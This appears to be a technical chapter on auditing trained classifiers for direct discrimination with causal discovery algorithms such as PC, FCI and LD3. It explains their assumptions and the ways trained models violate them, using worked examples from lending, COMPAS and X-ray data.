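With enough data, the PC algorithm's graph is correct if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and there are no hidden common causes. An auditor can rarely make the last assumption, because a model's output often depends on things that aren't logged.

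### What FCI's edges mean

FCI also starts by removing edges, but it needs extra tests because it allows for hidden common causes. If there are none, two variables with no edge between them are always independent given some set of their neighbours. *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains that when there are hidden common causes, the set may have to include more distant variables.

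FCI then puts a mark at each end of each remaining edge. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independences do not settle the matter. When one end is a model's output and the auditor has told FCI that the output causes no feature, the output's end always has an arrowhead. Sani and colleagues give the possible results for a feature F:

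| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F → output | F causes the output |
| F ↔ output | F does not cause the output, but a hidden common cause links them |
| F o→ output | F causes the output, or a hidden common cause links them, or both |
| No edge | F and the output are independent given some set of recorded variables |

An arrow in FCI's graph can represent either direct or indirect influence. If group membership affects savings and the model uses savings, but the log omits them, FCI may draw an arrow from group to the output. Group can also influence the output through recorded features without an edge between the two, as in the chain A → H → Y, where group (A) affects the output (Y) only through H.

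FCI needs evidence from other variables to draw a definite arrow into the output. In the four-variable example, it can draw H → Y because group and the decision are independent given income. If a hidden common cause were responsible for that edge instead, income would be a collider between group and the decision, and they would be dependent given income. If the log lacked age, FCI could conclude only H o→ Y.

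### Shapes, birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues first tried FCI on a network trained on simulated pictures, where they knew the true causes. Each of 5,000 pictures could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a rectangle, along with random noise. A simulated subject responded to a picture with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.5 − 2.5V − 1.75C)),

where V and C are 1 if the picture has a vertical bar and a circle respectively. The other shapes had no effect on the response but were related to those that did. Vertical bars appeared in one third of the pictures with a horizontal bar and in two thirds of the others, and both horizontal bars and circles made a rectangle more likely.

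The network learned to predict the response from the pixels and was right for 81% of 2,000 new pictures. Because the responses are partly random, this is about the best any classifier could do, which suggests that the network had learned to respond to vertical bars and circles. The researchers then gave FCI the network's output and the other three shapes, but withheld the circles to simulate a feature that nobody had annotated.

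The simulation's equations imply two conditional independences among these four variables. Horizontal bars are independent of the output given vertical bars, and vertical bars are independent of rectangles given horizontal bars. Removing the edges between these two pairs leaves a ring that runs from horizontal bars to vertical bars, the output, rectangles and back to horizontal bars. Horizontal bars and the output are independent without conditioning on rectangles, so rectangles are a collider between that pair. Vertical bars and rectangles are independent without conditioning on the output, so the output is also a collider. The edge between rectangles and the output therefore has an arrowhead at each end.

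FCI found this double-headed edge, which correctly indicates that rectangles do not affect the output and that something unrecorded, here the circle, affects both rectangles and the output. It classed vertical bars as a possible cause of the output. If the auditor also knew that vertical bars do not cause horizontal ones, the circle mark on the edge between vertical bars and the output would become a tail, making vertical bars a definite cause.

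Next, they trained a network on photographs of birds from nine groups, such as sparrows. It identified the group correctly in 87% of test pictures. People had annotated each picture with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers merged into 26 features to avoid combinations that rarely occur. They drew 50 bootstrap samples (random samples of the records, with repeats) and ran FCI on each, using a chi-squared test at the 0.05 threshold and holding at most four features fixed in each test. They then counted how often each feature had an arrow into the output with a tail or a circle at the feature's end. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape had such arrows most often.

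The popular explanation methods LIME and SHAP highlighted parts of the bird in the same task, but they could not separate wing shape from wing pattern, which occupy the same pixels. The causal graph has the advantage of using named features, but this helps only if somebody has annotated the right ones.

The X-ray experiment used 120 images with pneumonia and 119 without, and the network classified about 75% of test images correctly. The seven features were findings that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Across 100 bootstrap samples, atelectasis (partial lung collapse), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung) consistently appeared as possible causes of the output, while findings such as nodules did not.

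The choice of images weakens this result. The healthy images were those whose reports mentioned no findings, so every image with a finding was a pneumonia image. If a network recognised the pneumonia images by something other than the findings, such as the scanner, its output would also correlate with effusion. FCI might then draw the edge with a circle, which the stability count treats the same as a definite arrow.

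Bootstrap samples also exaggerate dependence, because resampling keeps the chance patterns in the original records and adds new ones. For two unrelated yes-or-no features, a chi-squared test at the 0.05 threshold rejects independence in about 17% of bootstrap samples.

### Judging a graph without knowing the truth

Sani and colleagues call their assessment of the bird and X-ray graphs subjective and say they have no expertise in either field. They find the X-ray result reassuring because the three findings matter in pneumonia. But plausibility is a poor test for an audit, which should catch models that rely on implausible features. Judging by plausibility also favours graphs that describe the subject matter instead of the model. Wing shape distinguishes groups of birds, so it will correlate with the output of any accurate classifier.

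Stability across bootstrap samples is not a much better measure, because if the log lacks an important feature, every sample lacks it too, and FCI can make the same mistake every time. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also uses FCI to explain models, and treats the edges it finds as candidate hypotheses.

Simulations such as the one with shapes provide a known correct answer, but only for models and data that somebody designed. For a real model, an auditor may know some of the inputs from the developer's documentation and can check whether the algorithm finds them. A stronger check is to alter the feature in the image and see whether the output changes, which Sani and colleagues suggested but did not do.

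### Searching only for direct causes

If the log contains every input, the auditor doesn't need FCI's edge marks, because the only question is which features have an edge to the output. To avoid holding every other feature fixed, as the test in Proposition 6 does, Chen and Bhatia search for the output's Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the output. They prove that this set is unique and contains exactly the direct causes under either of two assumptions:

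- **Canonicity:** some causal graph implies exactly the independences in the data. It need not be the true graph.
- **Weak faithfulness:** the output depends on each of its direct causes, whichever other features are held fixed.

Under weak faithfulness, a simple search is enough:

1. Start with all features as candidates and set d to 0.
2. For each candidate, test whether it is independent of the output given each set of d other candidates. Drop it as soon as one test finds independence.
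3. Increase d by 1 and repeat, until fewer than d + 1 candidates remain.

This search would fail on the lender's model after training with the fairness penalty. It would drop group at d = 0, because the penalty made group and approval independent overall. Canonicity still holds in this example, because the graph A → H ← Y implies the same independences. The graph makes no sense as a causal claim, since it has the decision affecting income, but it gives the right Markov boundary for Y. A variable's Markov boundary also includes the other causes of its effects, so the boundary of Y in this graph is income and group. A search that relies only on canonicity has to look for such indirect members too, which takes many more tests.

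Chen and Bhatia also found a way to skip tests. Suppose approval depends on age, and age is independent of group and income taken together. Approval must then still depend on age when group and income are held fixed, so we don't need to test for that dependence. For some distributions, this rule cuts the number of tests from exponential in the number of features to cubic.

The experiments tested the searches on random causal models with 100 variables, drawing 100,000 records from each and averaging results over 20 runs. The experiments where both assumptions held varied the number of direct causes from 7 to 10. Those where only canonicity held varied the maximum number of edges per variable from 7 to 10 and used M3B, an existing algorithm.

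| Search | Assumptions that hold | Accuracy, 7 → 10 | Tests, 7 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | Both | 93.1% → 84.8% | 2,171 → 4,309 |
| Simple search with skipping | Both | 93.7% → 85.2% | 1,497 → 2,142 |
| M3B | Canonicity only | 86.9% → 71.3% | 48,131 → 1,090,243 |
| M3B with skipping | Canonicity only | 86.9% → 71.2% | 41,865 → 1,009,157 |

These figures overstate the algorithms' accuracy. Whenever a search returned more direct causes than actually existed, the researchers kept only those with the lowest p-values, which requires knowing how many there are. Even with this help and 100,000 records, accuracy fell as the graphs became denser. The data also came from random probability tables, not from trained models.

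### Local discovery for direct discrimination

An auditor with a single excluded feature can narrow the search further. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, propose an algorithm called LD3 that asks only whether the excluded feature A is a direct cause of the outcome Y. It assumes that Y affects no recorded variable and that the data contain all of Y's direct causes, in addition to faithfulness and the Markov condition. LD3 works as follows:

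1. Drop every feature that is independent of both A and Y, and every feature that is related to Y but independent of it given A.
2. Set aside features that are independent of A but become dependent on A given Y. These may affect Y but are unrelated to A.
3. Test whether each remaining feature depends on Y given A and all the other features from steps 2 and 3. Keep it as a direct cause if it does.
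4. Check the features set aside in step 2 in a similar way, to complete the list of direct causes.
5. Test whether A and Y are independent given the direct causes kept in step 3. If they are dependent, report direct discrimination.

The number of tests LD3 runs grows only in proportion to the number of features. But for a model with a complete log, Proposition 6 lets us test the same thing once, without assuming faithfulness. LD3's advantage is that its last test holds fewer features fixed. In a linear simulation, estimates of the direct effect had about eight to ten times as much variance when adjusted for every feature as when adjusted only for those LD3 selected. However, the tests in step 3 hold nearly everything fixed, so they can run short of data even in a large log.

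Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to the COMPAS risk scores of 6,150 Black and white defendants. They compared it with PC and with LDECC, another algorithm that explores only part of the graph, at three significance thresholds. All three methods found that race directly affected the score. The developer's documentation lists juvenile delinquency among the score's inputs, which allows a partial check of the results. LD3 identified it as a direct cause at every threshold, while PC and LDECC never did.

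The agreement about race is weaker evidence than it looks, because the missing inputs that undermined ProPublica's regression can cause errors in all three algorithms too. These missing inputs also violate LD3's assumption about direct causes. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded variables may explain some of the effect.

They also studied whether sex affected who received a liver transplant in the United States, using data on more than 20,000 patients from each of two periods. Again, all the methods reported a direct effect. But PC's graphs also had arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age, and LDECC's results had the transplant decision affecting variables that precede it. PC ran 479 to 1,021 times as many tests as LD3.

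### Conflicting verdicts from the same data

*Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compares PC and FCI with two other algorithms, GES and SBCN, on a version of the COMPAS data with five variables (race, sex, age, prior offences and recorded reoffending). GES scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data and penalises complexity, while SBCN comes from earlier research on discrimination. PC and FCI found an edge from race to reoffending, but GES and SBCN did not. On the Adult data, only SBCN found a direct edge from sex to income. Reoffending and income are facts about people, not model outputs, so these graphs do not audit a model, but an auditor could face the same disagreement between algorithms.

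Even a single algorithm's output can support opposite conclusions. PC left the edge between race and age undirected. With an arrow from race to age, the part of the racial gap in reoffending that ran through age and sex was 0.096, to the disadvantage of non-white defendants. With the arrow reversed, it was −0.064, in their favour.

Neither arrow is believable, since race cannot change a person's age and age cannot change race. *Conditional Independence Tests*, a web page on the COMPAS and census data, confirms that race is related to both age and sex among these defendants. It notes that the data don't measure possible common causes, and that how people came to be included in the data may also explain these relationships. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) runs FCI on COMPAS but forbids direct edges between age, sex and race. The resulting graph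 may be more sensible, but it depends partly on the researchers' assumptions.

An auditor interested only in direct influence can ignore disputes about arrows between inputs. Binkytė and colleagues show that, when a third variable C affects the outcome, the same formula gives the direct effect of A whether A affects C or C affects A. The formula compares outcomes at each value of C. The dispute between PC and GES over whether race has any edge to the outcome still matters to that auditor.

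In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared the graphs produced by four algorithms with one that a medical expert helped draw for a dataset of 299 heart failure patients. The algorithms found only 6 to 10 of the expert's 27 connections. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with FCI's, though neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The expert's graph is an imperfect standard because it reflects one person's judgement and contains cycles, which these algorithms assume do not exist.

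In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three discovery procedures on the Adult data. Pathways that matter for fairness appeared in some graphs and were missing or unresolved in others. They recommend reporting such disagreement as a finding. They also warn that "no causal pathway identified", which is true only of a particular graph and set of variables, can easily become "does not causally affect" in a summary for decision-makers.

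### How one wrong test spreads

Some of this disagreement comes from errors in individual tests, because each result determines which tests the algorithm runs next and where it places arrowheads. Suppose one hospital marks 60% of its X-rays and another marks 40%. A classifier flags 80% of marked X-rays and 20% of unmarked ones, based only on the mark. The true graph is hospital → mark → output, and the classifier flags 56% of X-rays from the first hospital and 44% from the second.

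With 100 X-rays from each hospital, a standard test at the 0.05 threshold would miss this 12-point difference about 60% of the time. When it does, FCI would remove the edge between hospital and output and record them as independent without conditioning on anything. If the other tests were correct, FCI would then treat the mark as a collider. Since the output cannot cause the mark, FCI would draw mark ↔ output, which means that neither causes the other, even though the classifier relies entirely on the mark.

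Sani and colleagues' simulation comes close to the same kind of error. Rectangles are linked to the output in two ways that nearly cancel. Circles make both rectangles and a predicted response more likely, while horizontal bars make rectangles more likely and vertical bars less likely. If the network predicts a response whenever a picture contains a vertical bar or a circle, it does so for 76% of pictures with a rectangle and 73% of those without. With 5,000 pictures, a test at the 0.05 threshold detects that difference only about 58% of the time. When the test misses it, the double-headed edge that reveals the hidden cause disappears.

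A false positive in one test can also cause other errors in the graph. In PC's four-variable example, group and age are independent, but a test at the 0.05 threshold will find them dependent in 5% of logs, however long the logs are. Later tests then usually fail to remove the edge between them, because group and age are dependent given income. With that edge in place, PC can't identify income as a collider, and it returns a graph with no arrowheads.

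Averin and colleagues consider missed dependences especially harmful because they remove true edges and also corrupt the record of which variables separated each pair. Tests miss dependences more often as the algorithm conditions on more variables.

In the original version of PC, the result can depend on the order of the columns in the log, because removing one edge changes which neighbours are available for the next test. A variant called PC-stable updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all tests with a given number of fixed variables. This makes the graph reproducible, but it does not correct wrong test results. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single wrong result can affect the whole graph.

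### How many tests a graph needs

One way to reduce errors might be to run fewer tests. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, prove a limit on how far this can go. Let s be the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair has an edge and independence tests cannot determine the direction of any of these edges. Any constraint-based algorithm then needs at least

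2ˢ − s − 1

tests to be sure of the graph, even if no test ever makes a mistake. This is 1,013 tests for a group of 10 variables and more than a million for a group of 20. With fewer tests, there would always be a set of variables that the algorithm had never held fixed, and a different graph that only a test with that set could rule out.

The number of tests PC needs can grow exponentially with the largest number of neighbours any variable has, which may be much bigger than s. Franquesa Monés and colleagues propose an algorithm called GAS that comes close to the limit by working out which variables come earlier in the causal order while it removes edges. On a six-variable dataset about aircraft wing noise, GAS ran 46 different tests and PC ran 104.

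Running fewer tests did not always give a better graph. The experimenters had set the wing's angle themselves, so no other recorded variable could have affected it. Only PC's graph was consistent with this. In simulations with 50 variables, GAS was the most accurate method for dense graphs but less accurate for sparse ones.

An auditor may not need to run exponentially many tests. Franquesa Monés and colleagues note that if the causal order of the variables is known, one test per pair is enough, holding fixed everything else that comes before the later variable. A model's output comes after all its inputs, so with a complete log, testing an input against the output this way is the test in Proposition 6. The exponential number of tests comes from working out how the inputs affect one another, which an auditor with a complete log needs to know only for questions about indirect influence.

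## How trained models break the assumptions

Causal discovery algorithms usually assume faithfulness. The usual defence of this assumption is that effects of random size would almost never cancel exactly. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) also uses this argument. But a trained model's parameters are not random, because training adjusts them towards a goal, which may itself be an independence, such as equal approval rates for two groups. The test in Proposition 6 assumes positivity, which often fails because developers give a model several columns with the same information.

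### Inputs that duplicate each other

Suppose a lender's model receives the sex and title of each applicant, and every man in the log is "Mr" and every woman "Ms". One version approves 60% of men and 50% of women using the sex field, and another does the same using the title. Every possible log has the same probability under both versions, so no test of the log can show which one the lender uses.

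In this situation the test in Proposition 6 misses real influence. Applicants with the same title all have the same sex, so the auditor can't compare men and women who share a title. Applicants of the same sex also all have the same title, so testing title fails in the same way. Both inputs appear irrelevant, although the model relies on one of them. PC would delete the edges from both inputs to the output for the same reason.

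The auditor can check for this problem before testing by trying to predict the excluded feature from the other inputs. If the prediction is always right, positivity fails. If it is nearly always right, the test has much less power. For example, if title matched sex for 98% of applicants, a test of sex that holds title fixed would need about 13 times as many records as it would if the two were unrelated.

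One remedy is to treat sex and title as a single feature and test whether the output depends on the pair, given all the other inputs. If the test rejects independence, the model uses at least one of them. To find out which, someone has to run the model on applications in which the two disagree. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) notes more generally that if a variable's direct causes determine it exactly, they can replace it in any conditional distribution, so only interventions can identify it.

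It may not matter legally whether a model takes a protected feature as an input or computes it from other inputs. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) consider a protected feature z that is a function g(x) of the other inputs x. A developer can then rewrite any rule f(x, z) as f(x, g(x)), which never takes z as an input. Lipton et al. argue that the rewritten rule should be no less suspect than the original.

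An excluded feature in an image or text is always a function of the full input, so it can't vary when the whole input is held fixed, and there is nothing to test. Splitting the input into small parts doesn't help. Suppose a hospital's mark covers 100 pixels, which are all white when the mark is present and all black otherwise. Each pixel is redundant given the other 99, so a pixel-by-pixel search would find that none of them matters. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, recommend treating such a group of components as one variable, in this case a single yes-or-no column for the mark.

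The auditor must still decide how much of the rest of the picture to hold fixed. If the auditor holds all of it fixed and it also shows which hospital the picture came from, for example through the scanner's contrast, the mark is redundant again and the test will miss the mark's influence. If the auditor holds only a crude summary fixed, the details left out act as missing inputs and can cause false alarms.

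### Deterministic outputs and later decisions

Many classifiers always return the same output for the same input. This alone does not interfere with a test for direct influence, because the auditor holds every input fixed except the one under test. If a model approves all high-income applicants in group 0 and no one else, the approval rate among high-income applicants is 100% in group 0 and 0% in group 1, and a test will detect the difference.

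PC can miss the link between a model's output and a later decision in the log that depends on it. Suppose applicants have low, middle or high incomes, and a model gives a score of 0 for low incomes and 1 for the others. An officer who sees only the score approves 20% of applicants with a score of 0 and 80% of those with a score of 1. Given income, the score is fixed, so it adds no information about approval. Given the score, income adds none either, because the officer doesn't see it. PC therefore removes the edges connecting approval to income and to the score, leaving approval unconnected. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes this failure for any chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. The auditor can notice the error because the graph implies that approval is unrelated to the score, while the log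 shows a gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates between the two scores.

A deterministic output can also cause errors in the graph of the inputs. If the score is the sum of points for income and points for savings, the score and the savings together determine the income points. Income then looks independent of region given those two, and PC may delete a real edge between income and region. An auditor can prevent this by never conditioning on the output when testing whether two inputs are independent.

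*Factored space models* (2024) explains that d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a causal graph, misses some independences when some variables are functions of others. An extended rule, D-separation (with a capital D), takes these functions into account, but Yang and colleagues consider it unclear whether it captures every independence.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, propose an algorithm called DGES for such data. It has three phases:

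1. Find the deterministic clusters. Each is a minimal set of variables in which one is an exact function of the rest.
2. Run a version of GES, the algorithm that scores whole graphs, but disregard any independence that a deterministic relation produces. This leaves some superfluous edges.
3. Search exhaustively over each cluster and its neighbours for the graph with the best score. The method assumes that the true graph is the one with the fewest edges that can explain the data.

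In the example with income and savings, this can recover the officer's decision correctly. The decision needs one arrow if it comes from the score but two if it comes from income and savings, so the search selects the score. If income were the model's only input, an arrow from income and an arrow from the score would do equally well. The paper's guarantee covers a variable outside the cluster only if it has fewer direct causes inside the cluster than the cluster's size minus one. For two duplicate columns that number is one, so the guarantee covers only variables that neither column directly affects. It also excludes edges inside a cluster, including those from a deterministic model's inputs to its output. DGES therefore can't replace the test in Proposition 6.

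Li and colleagues also tried the algorithms on census records of 3,000 people. Two of the five columns were annual income and adjusted annual income, which differ only by a constant factor within a single year. PC connected the two incomes to each other and to nothing else. DGES linked sex and age to adjusted income, and unadjusted income to occupation. DGES therefore kept income connected to the other variables, but which income column it used for each link means little, since both columns contain the same information.

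The open-source library causal-learn includes the algorithm. According to its *DGES* page, the software finds clusters from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which reveal exact linear relations. It would therefore normally miss the cluster that a nonlinear model forms with its inputs. Yang and colleagues' own method also allows for hidden common causes, but it too assumes linear effects. It also requires each variable to have a source of variation that its direct cause lacks, and a score computed from income alone has no such source.

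### Cancellation through training

Let A be 0 or 1 for the two groups, and let the model's other input be X = 2A + e, where e is unrelated to group. The model returns

Y = X − 2A = e.

The model uses A in every case. For an applicant with X = 5, the output is 5 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. But across all applicants the output is independent of A, so an overall comparison of the groups won't reveal this, however long the log is.

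A test that holds X fixed will find this difference. Y is independent of A overall but depends on A given X, a combination that Ferrara and colleagues label "causally impossible" in Condor's table. It occurs here because two open paths cancel, A → X → Y with an effect of +2 and A → Y with an effect of −2. If the log is complete, an auditor who gets this combination should report direct influence.

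In the example, PC deletes the edge between A and Y in its first round of tests, then marks X as a collider and returns A → X ← Y. An arrow from the output into an input is impossible, so the auditor can tell that something has gone wrong.

Some developers build this balance on purpose. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) shows that if X = αA + e, a developer can recover e from A and X, and predictions based on e are then independent of A overall, a property known as demographic parity. The paper's own criterion is that a decision should stay the same if the person had belonged to the other group and their other features had changed as a result. The model above meets that criterion only because it uses A directly. Whether the model breaks a rule that says to ignore A depends on whether the rule concerns the input or the person's overall prospects.

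*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) points out that neither criterion implies the other. For example, the lender's model after the fairness penalty satisfies demographic parity because it approves 50% of each group overall, but it favours group 1 by 12 percentage points at each income level. If region explains why group and income are related, changing a person's group would leave their income the same and change their chance of approval by 12 points, so the model is not counterfactually fair. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) identifies causal graphs in which such criteria coincide, but one of its results assumes faithfulness between group, true outcome and model output, which training for equal outcomes can break.

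Lipton and colleagues explain why accurate models tend to end up in this situation. They distinguish treatment disparity, where a model formally treats groups differently, from impact disparity, where outcomes differ between groups. They prove that, among rules that keep the gap in approval rates below a chosen limit, the most accurate one sets a separate threshold for each group. For example, a lender might require an estimated repayment probability of at least 60% in group 0 and at least 50% in group 1. The lender would then approve an applicant with a probability of 55% only if they were in group 1. A developer who rewards both accuracy and equal outcomes therefore pushes any model that receives A towards using it directly.

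If the model doesn't receive A, the same training pushes it towards proxies. Lipton and colleagues simulated a firm that had hired people purely on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. They then trained a classifier to equalise hiring rates between men and women without giving it the applicants' sex at prediction time. The classifier nearly equalised the rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and it accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

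An auditor who holds every input fixed will find no dependence on sex, as with hair colour in the earlier loan example. If the auditor holds only experience fixed, women do better than men because more of them have long hair. Overall hiring rates are nearly equal, so this comparison again falls near the "impossible" cell, but the cause is a proxy rather than direct influence.

Such effects can be too small to detect in realistic logs. Lipton and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. They simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The applicants' other features predicted sex poorly. Given a random woman and a random man, a classifier identified the woman only 59% of the time. Even so, the constraint caused 43 of the roughly 4,500 test applicants, under 1%, to lose their places. Five of them were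 women whose other features resembled those of men. An auditor would need a long log to find a pattern this rare.

Approximate cancellation can also hide influence from an overall comparison. If training leaves a gap of one percentage point between two groups with approval rates near 50%, a test needs nearly 80,000 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions*, note that near-violations of faithfulness are surprisingly common even without such training, especially with many variables. They also give examples in which two variables are independent given one set of features but dependent given a larger set. An auditor who lacks some inputs should therefore repeat the test several times, holding a different set of features fixed each time.

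Ng and colleagues recommend searching for the graph with the fewest edges that is compatible with the independences in the data. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024), in *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning*, prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, no weaker condition than the one behind this search can guarantee a correct graph. The model above violates even this condition, because the true graph has three arrows, while PC's false graph, A → X ← Y, is compatible with the same independences and has only two. Teh and colleagues argue that learning graphs without faithfulness requires additional information, such as background knowledge. Here, knowing that the output cannot affect an input is enough to rule out the false graph.

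### Interactions

Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each applies online. A fraud model flags every online application from group 1, every branch application from group 0, and nothing else. It then flags 50% of each group, 50% of online applications and 50% of branch applications. Neither group nor channel alone helps predict the output, but together they determine it, a pattern called exclusive-or.

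Any search that starts by comparing features with the output one at a time misses this influence. PC returns a graph with no edges. LD3 drops the channel in its first step, because the channel is independent of both group and output, and then finds no direct discrimination. Chen and Bhatia's simple search also fails, because exclusive-or violates weak faithfulness. Exclusive-or violates their other assumption, canonicity, too, since no causal graph implies that all three pairs are independent while the three variables together are dependent.

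The test in Proposition 6 holds the channel fixed and can find the influence unless its statistic averages the two opposite gaps, as the residual covariance test (GCM) does.

A search for the graph with the fewest edges would find three that fit equally well, each with two of the variables pointing into the third. Only one has no arrow out of the output, so background knowledge is again enough to choose among them. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) proposes an assumption that allows for such cases. An auditor who has 20 features and does not want to hold all the others fixed at once could test the excluded feature while holding each of the other 19 fixed in turn. These 19 tests would find any exclusive-or between it and one other feature. Finding a pattern that involves three features would take another 171 tests, one for each pair of the other 19.

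The auditor can usually notice that something is missing. A deterministic output must depend on something, so a graph in which the output has no edges must be wrong. More generally, the auditor can train one flexible model to predict the output from all the logged inputs, and another from only the features with an edge to the output. If the first model predicts far better, the search has dropped a feature that matters. This check also works for duplicates and cancellation.

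An exclusive-or hides the model's use of group only when the data are perfectly balanced, which is less likely to happen by chance than by design. If 55% of each group applied online, the fraud model would flag 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and a test on 1,000 applications would detect that gap almost 90% of the time.

### Coarse outputs

Companies often log a decision but not the score behind it. Suppose that membership of group 1 lowers a score by one point, and that scores among otherwise similar applicants are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. If the groups are equally large, the number of applicants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect depends on what the log contains:

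| What the log records | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| Exact score | about 3,100 |
| Approval, with half of applicants approved | about 4,900 |
| Approval, with 5% approved | about 14,000 |
| Approval, with 1% approved | about 44,000 |

Rounding can remove all evidence that a model uses an excluded feature. If an applicant's legitimate features always give a multiple of ten, and membership of group 1 adds three points before the model rounds to the nearest ten, group membership never changes the output. In the strict sense, it has no direct influence on that output. But it would have one as soon as the company began to use the unrounded score, and an auditor could not discover this from the log.

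Averaging a model's scores can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose an X-ray model scores pneumonia and heart failure separately, and a hospital's mark on the image raises the first score by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. If the log contains only the average of the two scores, the mark appears to have no influence. Ninad and colleagues warn about the same problem when researchers reduce each group of variables to its first principal component, the weighted sum that varies most. The researchers would then miss a strong causal link between the second components.

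Coarsening the output cannot cause a false alarm, because if the exact score is independent of A given the legitimate features, so is anything computed from the score alone. False alarms can occur when the features that the auditor holds fixed are coarsened, as when income was recorded in bands earlier. The same problem affects audits of people who act on a model's score. Suppose an officer sees the exact score, but the log records only that it fell between 600 and 699. Within that band, group 0 averages 660 and group 1 averages 640. If each extra point raises the chance of approval by half a percentage point, the groups' approval rates will differ by 10 percentage points, even if the officer ignores group membership.

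*A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) tries to correct for discretization by estimating the covariances between the underlying continuous variables from the coarse records. Covariances fully describe dependence only under special conditions, such as normal distributions, so the correction is less reliable for the output of a nonlinear model. The method also reduces every variable to two categories, which wastes information. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids that step and so needs fewer records. For a trained model, the company normally has the underlying score, so asking for it is better than estimating it.

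### Outputs that shape later inputs

A deployed model's outputs can change the data that describe people, which causes false alarms if the auditor holds fixed a feature that the company updated after the decision. Suppose a model approves half the applicants in each group at random. Other banks then lend to everyone in group 0 and to nobody in group 1. A year later, everyone who got a loan from any bank has a good credit record, and nobody else does. Among people with good records, the model approved 50% of group 0 but 100% of group 1, because approval was the only way for members of group 1 to get a loan. The later credit record is a collider between group and approval. An auditor can avoid this error by checking the date of every column and asking for the inputs as they were when the model received them.

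With those inputs, feedback does not interfere with a test for direct influence, but it can hide how the inputs came about. If an earlier model rejected members of group 1 because of their group, they may now have shorter credit histories. A new model that uses only credit history will pass the test, even though it continues the effects of the old discrimination. The auditor could discover this only from older logs.

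Feedback also means that the same people return, so a log may contain many records for each person, while most tests assume independent records. Suppose 1,000 customers each appear ten times with the same recorded features, and the remaining variation in their scores comes from an unlogged input that is unrelated to group and never changes. Ten records of a customer then contain no more information than one, but GCM would count them as ten independent observations, and its false alarm rate would be 54% instead of 5%. An auditor who notices repeated customer numbers can keep one record per person, or shuffle group membership between people instead of between records.

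### Records kept only for accepted cases

If a lender keeps only the files of approved applicants, every logged decision is an approval, so an auditor cannot test whether decisions depend on group. If the files also contain scores, the auditor can test those, but selection weakens the evidence. Suppose that at a given income, scores in group 0 are equally likely to be 50, 60, 70 or 80, and that the model subtracts ten points for group 1. The lender keeps files with scores of at least 60. The average score in those files is 70 for group 0 and 65 for group 1, so the ten-point penalty appears as a five-point difference. The log also contains fewer members of group 1, which further reduces the test's power.

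This kind of selection cannot cause a false alarm by itself. If the model ignores group, and whether a file survives depends only on the score and on the features held fixed, the surviving scores are still independent of group.

False alarms can occur when group also affects which files are kept. Suppose the model ignores group and the four scores are equally likely in both groups, but an officer accepts members of group 0 from 60 points and members of group 1 only from 70. Among accepted applicants, group 0 averages 70 points and group 1 averages 75. The model then seems to favour group 1 because the officer discriminates against that group.

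A sharp lower limit on the scores, or gaps in the application numbers, can alert the auditor to missing files. Software offers little help. *Causal-learn* (2023), which introduced the library, lists a version of PC for data with missing values, but selective logging removes whole records. The auditor needs the refused applications and their scores.

### Model updates within the log

A log that spans an update mixes the outputs of two models. Suppose the first version of a lender's model approves 80% of high-income applicants and the second approves 60%, both regardless of group. Each version handles 1,000 of these applicants, but group 1 makes up 30% of them under the first version and 70% under the second.

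| High-income applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 560 of 700 approved (80%) | 240 of 300 approved (80%) |
| Second version | 180 of 300 approved (60%) | 420 of 700 approved (60%) |
| Whole log | 740 of 1,000 approved (74%) | 660 of 1,000 approved (66%) |

An auditor who doesn't know about the update will almost certainly reject independence. Updates can also hide a real dependence. If the first version favours group 1 by ten percentage points and the second favours group 0 by ten, the gaps cancel in a log with equal numbers of cases from each group under each version.

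The remedy is to add a column for the model version and hold it fixed. Günther and colleagues use such labels to combine datasets from different sources, such as measurements of rivers in different places. They prove that, under their assumptions, a label removes confounding caused by anything that is constant within a dataset, even if it was not recorded. An example in a lender's log would be an approval threshold that changed only when the model did.

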